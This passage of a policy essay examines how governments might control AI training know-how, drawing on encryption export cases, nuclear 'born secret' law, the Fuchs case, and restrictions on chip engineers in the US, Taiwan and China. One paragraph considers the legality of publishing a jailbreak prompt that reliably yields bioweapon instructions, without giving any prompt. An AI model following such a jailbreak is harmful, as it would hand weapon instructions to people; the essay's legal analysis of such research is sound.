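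If BIS listed training technology, a lab would keep its most valuable methods secret and apply for licences. The incentive to publish would matter for the many techniques that are useful but replaceable. No US lab has this reason to publish now, because BIS does not list training technology.

Publishing also removes only the published information from export controls. The laser builders Collins studied had read the articles and still needed to ask questions. If a training method were on the control list and its developer published a paper on it, answering a question that the paper did not cover could still require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security takes a similar view of encryption products, advising that a product does not become publicly available merely because it incorporates open-source code. A lab's private training system would presumably not become publicly available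 just because papers had described some of its methods.

The results of safety research could also be exempt from export controls even if the work behind them was not. Suppose a team studied how a model represents deception and planned to publish everything it found. If BIS listed model weights as a controlled item without an exemption for staff, a foreign member of the team might still need a licence to inspect the weights.

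BIS could keep AI technology under export control even after it is published, as the government did with encryption in 1996. That would bring back the First Amendment argument that Bernstein and Junger made.

### Licensing what engineers say

If BIS listed training technology and required a licence before an American engineer could tell his Chinese colleague why a run had failed, the engineer could argue that his explanation is more clearly speech than source code is. The Ninth Circuit majority thought Bernstein's English instructions were, if anything, closer to the core of the First Amendment than his code. It also held that the right at stake belonged to the speaker, so the listener's nationality did not weaken it.

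The engineer would need a licence before he spoke, and by the time it arrived he would probably have stopped caring about that run. If officials could refuse one whenever they saw a conflict with national security or foreign policy, he could complain, as Bernstein did, that their discretion was unlimited.

The government's best reply is that Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish, whereas this engineer works for a company that has chosen secrecy and whose contract already forbids him to tell outsiders. If his employer agreed to publish the explanation, he could give it to anyone without a licence. The government could therefore argue that it is regulating the transfer of a trade secret to a particular person, not public debate. It could add that national security can outweigh speech, as the Sixth Circuit accepted. The same court upheld Roth's conviction for sharing military data with foreign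 students, although his appeal concerned what he knew, not free speech.

This reply works well for confidential training methods and even better for model weights, because nobody reads weights to learn an idea the way programmers read source code. Judge Nelson's argument about function fits weights well, and neither court ruled on object code, their closest equivalent. But the reply fails if BIS controls information even after publication, or prevents a willing author from publishing.

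A jailbreak would be a difficult case because it may be a few sentences of ordinary English that cause a computer to do something dangerous. The majority in Bernstein's case considered a future in which computers obeyed spoken commands, and said this should not give the government unlimited power to restrain speech. A safety researcher who wanted to publish a jailbreak would be in much the same position as Bernstein. But if the prompt reliably produced instructions for a biological weapon, the government would have a stronger case than it had against him, because it could argue that publication would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

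Much of the court's objection in 1999 was to the licensing procedure, which BIS could improve by defining the controlled technology narrowly, setting a firm deadline for decisions and letting a judge review refusals. A ruling on Legion LegalTech's claim about informational materials might have shown how courts would treat such controls on AI, but no court is known to have issued one before Lutnick withdrew his order.

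## Nuclear weapons secrecy and security clearances

Congress has controlled knowledge of nuclear weapons more strictly than any other technical knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a bomb design can be secret even if a private citizen works it out on their own, and the government must investigate people before letting them see official designs. A similar law for AI would fill two gaps in the other regimes: officials ordinarily cannot classify a company's own work, and the deemed-export rule does not restrict what Americans tell each other. Because whole countries have tried to use stolen nuclear documents, nuclear history also provides evidence on a larger scale than Collins's study of lasers about how much such documents help a rival.

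### Secret from the start

The Act calls this information Restricted Data. The legal definition, reproduced by FindLaw, covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is restricted automatically from the moment it exists until officials remove it from the category, whereas ordinary classification requires an official's decision. Lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born secret". According to the Wikipedia article *Born secret*, scholars consider the doctrine unique in US law because it can make discussing already public information a crime.

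The Energy Department's regulations make the doctrine less automatic in practice for private researchers than its name suggests. Under eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data*, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that information produced privately, without a government contract, is Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice, according to a related regulation on CustomsMobile, though the notice need not reveal any details. Information can still be Restricted Data even if the government neither owns nor paid for the work.

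Government contractors and licence holders must agree in writing not to let anyone access Restricted Data before an official investigation of the person's "character, associations, and loyalty", according to the statute's text on govinfo. The requirement applies to Americans as well as foreigners. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life, according to the penalty sections on govinfo. Someone who only has reason to believe the data will be used that way faces at most ten years. Both offences cover "information" as well as documents, so prosecutors can bring a case over a conversation, but they must prove what the speaker intended or had reason to believe.

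A leak does not automatically declassify Restricted Data. Federal rules in the eCFR bar people with access from confirming or correcting Restricted Data that appears in public, because readers would learn from an insider's comment which version to trust. If AI labs had the same rule, an engineer could not tell a journalist that a training recipe circulating online was wrong.

### The hydrogen bomb article

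In 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a journalist without a clearance, had inferred the design from unclassified material and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case a few months later, after others had published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the Act can justify censoring a private author. According to the Wikipedia article *Restricted Data*, this is the only time the government's power to censor in this way has reached the courts.

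*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes how the lawsuit backfired by drawing attention to the article and, in effect, officially confirming some of Morland's guesses. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed 1956 weapons report, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. By the late 1980s an illustrated coffee-table book discussed hydrogen bomb design in detail.

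The majority in Bernstein's encryption case left room for blocking a sufficiently harmful publication. A hydrogen bomb design is about as strong a candidate as there could be, yet the government could not keep the basic idea secret once outsiders were able to work it out. General ideas about training AI models are probably harder to protect, since many more people outside the frontier labs study the subject and can run experiments on their own computers. The hydrogen bomb case is a weaker guide to a lab's unpublished training logs, which nobody could reconstruct from public sources.

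### What weapon designers could not write down

In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published the main study of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories about unclassified aspects of how they worked.

The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but did not fully trust them. One said that the programs explained at best 95% of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only 50%. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the energy that a test explosion released. They relied on judgment for what the programs could not settle, such as which approximations to trust or whether a scratch on a part mattered. One designer had tried to write all this down in a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". New recruits took about five years to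 become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, mostly by working beside senior colleagues. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, and another about seventy.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if everyone stopped designing and building these weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, much of this judgment would disappear. Later engineers would still have the documents but would have to reinvent a good deal. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, Linton Brooks, then head of the agency that runs the US weapons programme, said that one bus could carry everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment. His remark shows that the group was shrinking, but not that their successors would fail. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so no test has shown whether they would.

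The interviews also have a weakness, which the two sociologists acknowledge. Many weapon designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that computers could not replace experience helped their case. They also worked on light, highly refined weapons that left little margin for error, while a heavier, cruder bomb leaves more.

The study therefore also looked at countries that had tried to copy a bomb. In 1945 the Soviet Union received a detailed description and diagram of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Soviet scientists still took four years to test their own version, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said the Soviets had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

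Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, but building a bomb still took five years. The first plans for Britain's atomic research centre allowed for fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors, but by early 1952 the whole programme had more than 5,000, with over 1,000 on weapons alone. Many of the difficulties were practical, such as explosives that shrank unevenly in their moulds.

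These timings cannot isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to build an industry to make plutonium, and Britain was short of money and skilled staff. However, France developed a bomb in about five years and China in about nine, both without anyone who had designed one before, and the first test of every known foreign programme seems to have worked. Missing know-how apparently made these programmes slower and more expensive but did not stop any of them.

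### Three young physicists at Livermore

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. Robert Selden joined the next year, and Pipkorn later left. The men did three person-years of work over two and a half years. They could have designed a simpler uranium weapon much sooner, but chose plutonium partly because it was a more interesting problem.

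They submitted their final design in December 1966. Decades later, Dobson recalled that James Frank, the experienced designer who managed the project, had told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". According to the National Security Archive (2025), the explosion would have been on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* that the report attracted attention when officials declassified it in 2003 because it suggested that essentially no secrets were left in nuclear weapons design. The men had still needed clearances, because anything they invented would be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they created it.

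The Nuclear Museum says it is unclear whether they succeeded, because officials have redacted so much of the public version. That seems a little too cautious, since Frank saw the full design and the laboratory told other agencies that the experiment had worked. But outsiders cannot check this, and nobody built the bomb.

The physicists also had help beyond public sources. They could use the laboratory's computers and send written requests to senior Livermore staff, who stood in for a real country's support teams. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew that a bomb was possible. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

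The experiment and the interviews are compatible because they mostly concern different tasks. Livermore's physicists showed that talented newcomers could produce a plausible design on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is mainly about making the parts, judging whether a finished weapon will work, and improving it. Frank himself told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

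AI labs face a similar gap between a published method and a working model, but a rival can probably close it faster. Weapon designers had few full tests to learn from, whereas an engineer with enough chips can run many small experiments in a week. The largest training runs, however, are expensive and rare, like nuclear tests. Once a lab releases a model, rivals also know that the new ability is possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that later weapons programmes had the same advantage.

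### The vetted spy

Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee who became a British subject in 1942 and went to Los Alamos with the British scientific mission. He worked on some of the most sensitive parts of the plutonium bomb. In June 1945 he drove to Santa Fe and gave a courier a package containing his description of the bomb.

British security officers had checked Fuchs before he joined the secret work, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance. The British had an old, accurate report from a German consulate that he was a communist, but they gave it little weight because it came from the Nazi government. Fuchs went on spying after the war, and investigators identified him only after American codebreakers read some Soviet messages. He confessed in 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years.

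A clearance depends on how well officials judge the evidence they have, and in Fuchs's case they had the decisive fact and dismissed it. Investigators today would probably pay more attention to his politics. They would have more trouble identifying someone with no suspicious past who changes sides later, or someone who spies for money. The Fuchs case shows that the system can fail, but not how often, because nobody can count the spies whom clearances have kept out.

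Screening Fuchs by nationality would have done no better. The deemed-export rule, had it existed and applied to him, would have treated him as British, and Britain was then the closest US ally. A check on his associations at least had a chance of catching him.

The package probably helped the Soviet programme less than one might expect. Together with an official American history of the project, it gave Khariton's team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once, but they still had to learn to build the bomb. Fuchs was in some ways more useful to Britain because he could talk to his colleagues there every day. They found his memory of Los Alamos outstanding, and he had also taken written material from the laboratory without permission. A rival that hires an engineer from an AI lab gets the more complete kind of help that Fuchs gave the British.

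### Compartments

Clearance systems limit the damage from someone like Fuchs by dividing up the work, so that each person learns only what their job requires. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, wanted the work strictly divided, but Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, held regular meetings where its scientists could discuss the whole problem. He thought they would solve it faster that way, though the meetings also gave a spy inside the laboratory more to report.

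Britain's experience suggests that dividing knowledge limits what people can take with them. British scientists had worked in many parts of Los Alamos, but not all. They could list the bomb's components but knew little about handling plutonium metal, and none knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not damage.

The harm secrecy does to research is harder to measure. Some of the best evidence is an unintended result of the Nth Country Experiment. Livermore kept the experiment's physicists isolated and let them communicate with its experts only in writing, so that the experts would not give hints through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Frank (1967) writes in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* that the physicists therefore missed the "vital feedback process" of explaining and defending their ideas to a larger group. In the same report, the physicists describe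 how much time they spent wording requests and interpreting the answers. Early on, they put off some questions and never asked others because they did not want senior staff to think them foolish.

This was a tiny, part-time project, and most compartments are less severe. But compartments would cause a similar problem in an AI lab, where an engineer might ask a colleague about a strange result five times in a day. If each question needed a written request and a need-to-know decision, she would ask fewer. The weapon designers in MacKenzie and Spinardi's study also relied on colleagues to criticise their designs before anyone built them.

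Livermore's early history also suggests that access to documents is not enough. Its cleared staff could read the Los Alamos documents when it opened in 1952, but the two laboratories were on bad terms, which made it harder to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests failed, and the first left the bomb tower standing. But Livermore had chosen an unusual design, so poor communication was probably only part of the reason.

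An AI company could limit the most sensitive details to a small team without isolating everyone else. Deciding who belongs on that team would be the hard part, because people in data, engineering and safety may all need to know why a training run failed.

### Foreign scientists at the national laboratories

The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, three of which (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) are responsible for nuclear weapons. Most of the others do mainly unclassified research in subjects such as physics, energy and computing, and foreign scientists often visit or work there. They do not need a clearance, but the department screens them and can refuse access.

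The rules are stricter at the weapons laboratories, where the law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas since April 2025, MeriTalk reports. The ban does not cover the other laboratories. Before it took effect, Paul Dabbar, a former Energy Department under secretary, told a Senate hearing that it should cover them too. He argued that Chinese law requires citizens to hand over information when the state demands it.

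In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republicans asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from the national laboratories and from their information and technology. *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026) presents the request as a way to protect American AI. The senators were particularly worried about the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme to advance AI through the laboratories. According to The Washington Times (2026), they wrote that the department had approved as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in recent years, not counting permanent residents. They argued that so many applicants could overwhelm the screeners, that screening could not reliably identify members of the Communist Party, and that Beijing could pressure scientists who had no link to the government.

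Cotton and Senator Mike Lee wrote again in June. Their letter, published by Lee (2026), cites about 1,900 short-term visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports a total of more than 5,000 for all kinds of access. These figures count visits and assignments, so some people may be counted more than once. The figures also do not show how many visits or assignments involved sensitive work.

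The two senators had introduced the GATE Act, a bill to restrict access, in March 2025. Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026) says that Democrats on the energy committee are blocking it. A House version from August 2026 would cover all 17 laboratories and add Cubans to the four nationalities already barred from the weapons sites, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

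Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue in Just Security that AI companies can protect national security and still recruit the best foreign researchers if they vet individuals according to risk. The same reasoning applies fairly well to the unclassified laboratories. A screener can distinguish a student who wants to use a telescope camera from an engineer trained at a Chinese military university. A ban treats them alike, and it does nothing about a spy with a British passport.

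The senators' point about pressure is harder to answer, because vetting examines past conduct and cannot predict whether officials in China will threaten a researcher's parents next year. That risk does not depend entirely on citizenship, since a naturalised American may also have parents in China. The existing law is a reasonable compromise for the national laboratories because weapons work and open research mostly take place at different sites. At an AI company, by contrast, an engineer may work on the most secret training run and a paper for publication from the same laptop.

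### How AI labs differ from bomb laboratories

Nuclear secrecy has had several advantages that have little to do with the wording of the Atomic Energy Act.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government ownership | The government owns the laboratories and the weapons | Private companies own the labs and the models |
| Few sites | A small number of guarded sites | A few companies, with offices and data centres in several places |
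| Scarce materials | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips, which companies buy in large numbers |
| Commercial market | None for weapons | Customers in many countries |
| Foreign-born workforce | Important in the 1940s; citizens now do almost all the classified work | Large, and includes people on temporary visas |

Getting the materials is probably the main obstacle to building a bomb. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal, lists enriched uranium or plutonium first among the things a country needs, ahead of physicists and computing power. The Livermore physicists' report estimated that a plutonium plant would cost about $60 million to build, in 1960s money, and $10 million a year to run. Someone who stole a bomb design would therefore still have most of the work ahead. A shortage of chips similarly hinders training a new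 model, but is much less of an obstacle to running stolen weights.

The lack of a market also made secrecy easier, because a weapons laboratory never had to let the public use its product. For nuclear energy, however, Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to let private companies build reactors, and officials later declassified much of the relevant technology. If Congress created a Restricted Data category for AI, it would immediately face similar pressure.

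The nuclear precedent is most promising for AI if officials limit the secret to a small number of people. When the whole country had fifty to eighty expert weapon designers, the government could investigate each of them thoroughly and wait for the results. A frontier lab might be able to do the same for the few people who can copy its best model's weights, but training know-how is spread across a much larger and more international group. *US should consider barring Chinese citizens from its national labs, Senate hears* (Han) gives the foreign-born share of the US science and technology workforce as 19%, and it is almost certainly higher among leading AI researchers.

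If Congress made "all data concerning" the training of frontier models secret in the same way, the Chinese engineer in the earlier example would have to leave her project, and her American colleagues would have to stop work until they had clearances. Unlike an export licence for the weights, the law would cover what she already remembered about failed training runs. She could face life in prison for explaining them to a new employer in order to help China, but only if American prosecutors could prove what she had said and bring her back for trial.

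## Restrictions on chip engineers and on China's AI researchers

Governments rarely find out what an engineer tells a new employer, but they can restrict whom she works for and where she travels. The United States and Taiwan have placed such restrictions on people who know how to make advanced chips, and China has reportedly placed them on AI researchers. These restrictions can cover citizens and former employees, whom the deemed-export rule mostly does not cover, but they interfere much more with people's lives than that rule does.

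### Americans in Chinese chip plants

Until October 2022, an American engineer at a memory chip plant in Wuhan could usually repair a Japanese machine without a licence. If neither the machine nor its manual was subject to the EAR, he was not exporting anything. On 7 October BIS closed this gap as part of a large package of controls on China's chip industry. The restriction applied to "US persons". ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* explains that these include citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. American companies and anyone physically in the United States also count.

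According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS implements new Chinese supercomputer and semiconductor manufacturing export controls* (2022), Americans now needed a licence to ship, transfer or service an item not covered by the EAR, or to help someone else ship or transfer one, if they knew the item was for making chips at an advanced plant in China. A plant making processors counted as advanced if it used three-dimensional transistors, or the 16- or 14-nanometre generation of manufacturing technology or anything newer. (More advanced generations are labelled with smaller numbers.) Memory chips had separate thresholds.

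An "item" in the EAR can be technology as well as a machine, so an American who taught Chinese colleagues a Japanese manufacturing process could be transferring an item. But BIS would not always have to prove what he had told anyone, because repairing a machine himself would count as servicing even if he explained nothing. This makes the rule easier to apply to tacit knowledge than the deemed-export rule, which requires a release of technology.

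Three weeks later BIS issued guidance, summarised by JD Supra (2022), that excluded administrative and clerical work from the restrictions. An American could therefore still prepare a Chinese chip plant's accounts.

BIS stretched its legal authority to restrict chip engineers. Congress had let it control Americans' support for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence, but not their work on chips in general. BIS therefore sent what was in effect an is-informed letter to the whole country, telling Americans that helping to make advanced chips in China could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

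The same package exempted some deemed exports, an exemption that Commerce's inspector general later criticised. BIS was therefore stricter with some Americans working in China than with some Chinese engineers working in the United States.

### Who left

Nobody has published a reliable count of the Americans who left. In October 2022 The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, but most of the people affected were probably more junior engineers. Within days of the restrictions, the American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research pulled staff out of Yangtze Memory, China's main maker of flash memory, and the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave.

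A widely shared post at the time exaggerated when it claimed that every American in Chinese chip manufacturing had resigned overnight. Gerald Yin, who founded the Shanghai equipment maker AMEC and was then a US citizen, stayed in charge. AMEC's annual report published in 2025 listed him as a Chinese citizen. Renouncing US citizenship is drastic, but it may be easier than resigning for someone whose company and career are in Shanghai.

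In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or close partner countries, unless the employer was majority-owned by a Chinese company. ASML's American engineers could then resume serving Chinese customers where other controls allowed it. The rule still restricted Americans who worked for Chinese companies. As with the 2025 rule on model weights, BIS chose to trust employees of friendly companies and focus on where the technology was going.

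The harm the departures did to China is very hard to isolate, because BIS restricted equipment, parts and finished chips on the same day. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, still produced a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone that went on sale in 2023. ArentFox Schiff was probably right to predict that it would become very difficult, "if not impossible", for Americans to do engineering research for Chinese chip companies. But the companies could still hire engineers from elsewhere, and one of the most important people at SMIC was from Taiwan.

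### Liang Mong-song's three employers

Liang worked for nearly 20 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He was a key figure in its work on FinFETs, a type of three-dimensional transistor. According to AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules*, he left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for a promotion to head all its research and development.

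He joined Samsung's chip division in July 2011, after his non-compete agreement with TSMC expired. Cult of Mac relays a report that after leaving TSMC he also taught veteran Samsung employees at a South Korean university that Samsung sponsored. A clause that only bars someone from taking a job with a rival might not stop him from teaching the rival's staff.

TSMC sued, and Taiwan's Supreme Court ruled in its favor in August 2015. The court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year and from disclosing TSMC's trade secrets. *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), by the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO, adds that he was also barred from passing on information about TSMC's research staff, to keep Samsung from using it to recruit them. TIPLO considers this the first time a Taiwanese court had barred a former executive from working for a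 competitor after a non-compete agreement had expired.

Liang had argued that a ban violated his right to work, according to Display Daily's *TSMC Wins Ruling Against Former Executive*. That article reports that the Supreme Court overturned a decision in his favour, while PhoneArena's *Court rules that Samsung stole trade secrets from TSMC* reports that it upheld a lower court's ban. Either way, the final ruling left only about four months of the ban to run.

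By then Samsung was already selling chips made with its 14-nanometre process. PhoneArena reports that the court had seen evidence that the two companies' chips became extremely similar between the 65-nanometre generation and the latest one. The Taiwanese magazine CommonWealth gave Liang much of the credit for Samsung reaching 14 nanometres first. The resemblance does not show how much came from him, because rivals working on the same problem often arrive at similar designs and Samsung had thousands of other engineers. If he did teach Samsung something decisive, he had about four years to do it before the Supreme Court ruled.

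The order applied to Samsung and later expired. In October 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, then struggling to get beyond the 28-nanometre generation. By the end of 2019 SMIC was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips. In a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, he wrote that his team had gone from 28 to 7 nanometres in three years, which would normally take at least ten. He was quarrelling with the board and had reason to emphasise his own contribution, but SMIC persuaded him to stay. He had left TSMC eight years before he joined SMIC, so any documents he remembered would have been badly out of date. He more likely brought judgment about how to organise the work and which problems to solve first.

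### Taiwan's law on core technologies

Taiwan has since gone much further than the court did. In 2022 its legislature made it a crime to obtain trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for China or other hostile foreign forces, or to leak such secrets to them. The penalty is five to twelve years in prison. The government's first list of these technologies, issued in December 2023, has 22 entries, including chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below.

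This offence still depends on the transfer of a secret. In August 2025 prosecutors brought the first major case, against three current and former TSMC engineers who had allegedly photographed data on the company's 2-nanometre process for a Japanese equipment maker. As in the deemed-export cases, investigators had copies as evidence.

Under a companion law, anyone who works on a core technology with substantial government funding needs official approval to travel to mainland China, both during the work and for three years after it ends. An engineer who goes without permission can be fined up to NT$10 million (roughly $300,000), even if she takes no documents and talks to nobody. Engineers on projects that TSMC pays for itself generally need no approval, so the requirement leaves out much of the company's most valuable work.

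If these rules had existed in 2017, they might not have stopped Liang. He had left TSMC much more than three years earlier, and taking a job at SMIC is not in itself leaking a trade secret. Taiwan could have barred him for life from working in China, but few people would then want to start a career in its chip industry.

### ASML's veterans in Shenzhen

The best-documented recent case of gaining know-how by hiring experienced engineers is a secret Chinese project to build an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. These machines print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. Only ASML makes them. It sells them for about $250 million each and has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025.

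Most of the account comes from two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. The Chinese authorities and Huawei did not respond to questions. The sources told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the veterans' intimate knowledge of them. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology. His team at a Shanghai institute applied for eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

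Experience alone was not enough. The Shenzhen prototype generates extreme-ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. The main difficulty was the optical system. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and each takes months to make. A Chinese research institute in Changchun had to develop a substitute, which still needed a lot of refinement. The team also salvaged parts from older ASML machines, bought others through intermediaries, and used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon.

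ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and its customers produced the first commercial EUV chips in 2019. The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. If the 2030 forecast holds, the Chinese team will have taken only about five years to get from its prototype to working chips. The veterans do not account for all the time saved, because the team also knows from ASML's success that the method works. Techzine's *How close is China’s EUV project to eliminating ASML’s monopoly?* makes this point and identifies the supply chain as the main remaining uncertainty.

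The project also aims to make tacit knowledge usable by later recruits. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines while a camera over each desk records their work. Anyone who successfully reassembles a component earns a bonus. Similar recordings would have helped the laser builders Collins studied by showing them where the capacitor went.

ASML could do little to stop the recruitment. Former employees must still keep its secrets, but European privacy laws limit how far the company can track them, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer, who filed for bankruptcy and now operates in Beijing with government support, according to court documents. The recruiters favoured recently retired engineers born in China, who had fewer professional ties to lose. Signing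 bonuses started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

A Dutch version of the US-persons rule would have covered any of them who had become Dutch citizens, but not those who had kept only Chinese citizenship. It would also have been hard to enforce, because the project hid who worked there. Recruits received identity cards in false names and used aliases even with former colleagues. Two people told Reuters that China had given passports to some naturalised citizens of other countries and let them keep both nationalities, although Chinese law forbids this.

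Controls on machines and parts seem to have achieved more in this case. Reuters' sources believed that export restrictions had slowed China's chip industry for years, and optics were still holding the prototype back after the experts had arrived. In AI, the nearest equivalent to the Zeiss mirrors is a large supply of advanced chips. An engineer who left a frontier lab for a company with enough chips would not face a similar wait.

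### Travel limits on China's AI staff

China's AI companies now have secrets that foreign rivals want, and the government appears to be protecting those secrets partly by keeping people in the country. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials were worried that travellers would reveal confidential information, and that the United States might detain executives to gain leverage in negotiations. The next month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand their passports to its parent company.

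No published rule sets out who must do this, for how long, or how to appeal, and the reports do not establish how common the practice is. An employee who wants to visit a sick relative abroad presumably has to persuade a manager, who has reason to be cautious. Some chip workers face tighter limits. According to Reuters' sources, Huawei employees on semiconductor teams often sleep at work and are not allowed to go home during the week.

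Holding a researcher's passport is a crude but effective way for officials to stop her from carrying tacit knowledge abroad. They do not have to identify which parts of her experience are sensitive, or rely on her to judge what she may say at foreign conferences, because she cannot attend them. However, she can still talk to foreign colleagues by video, and Chinese labs publish a lot of their work.

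The restrictions may also hurt China's efforts to recruit researchers from abroad. China has spent heavily to bring Chinese scientists back, but a researcher in California who reads about confiscated passports has a good reason to stay there.

### Twenty-three technologies

In October 2026 China proposed formal export controls on AI. *Announcement No. 48* (2026), issued jointly by the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry, lists 40 technologies for control, 23 of which concern large models, AI agents, computing clusters or information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

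The draft would ban all exports of some AI technologies, including technology for AI systems that write and alter malicious code. It would also ban exports of the core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other technologies, such as AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities, would need a licence. The abilities of these tools are close to those that worried American officials about Fable 5. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions Chinese concern about Anthropic's Mythos.

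The controls do not cover anything already made public through open-source release or academic papers. A company would need a licence before open-sourcing an unpublished technology on the restricted list, but the Ministry of Commerce (2026) told journalists that it would approve these licences more or less on filing. It said the same of joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards, and data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad.

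The ministry also answered the question that Lutnick's letter to Anthropic left open. It explained that the test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad counts as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface does not. Officials had reportedly discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and others earlier in the year, so companies may have feared something stricter. Later in October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that AI companies could keep selling their products as usual, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

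The draft would do little to control knowledge that people carry with them. Companies would have to register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under a foreign owner. None of these covers an engineer who resigns from DeepSeek and joins a lab in Singapore. A fourth category covers any other situation the ministry specifies by notice, so officials could later try to add job changes.

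The wording of the regulations behind the list might hinder them. The regulations define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, which includes technical services. If DeepSeek sent the engineer to Singapore to set up a customer's training system, her advice could count as an export. Her resignation would be hard to describe as a transfer of this kind. China's separate 2020 Export Control Law covers Chinese citizens and companies that supply controlled items to foreigners, but the ministry did not base this announcement on it.

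China also has no obvious reason to use the list for this purpose while its companies can hold their employees' passports. The passport controls may substitute for a rule on tacit knowledge, which would be very hard to write.

### Restricting work instead of disclosure

The measures in the chip industry and the reported Chinese travel limits mostly avoid the question of whether a particular conversation released controlled technology.

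| Measure | Who it covers | What it restricts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export rule | Anyone sharing controlled technology with a foreign person in the United States | The disclosure | When the technology leaves the control list or the recipient gets a green card |
| US-persons rule on chips | US citizens and green card holders anywhere, and anyone in the United States | Supplying or servicing advanced Chinese chip plants | When BIS changes the rule or the person gives up US status and leaves |
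| Taiwan's travel rule | People with government-funded work on core technologies | Travel to mainland China without approval | Three years after the work ends |
| Court order against Liang | Liang | Working for Samsung | 31 December 2015 |
| China's reported travel limits | Some AI staff | Foreign travel | No published limit |

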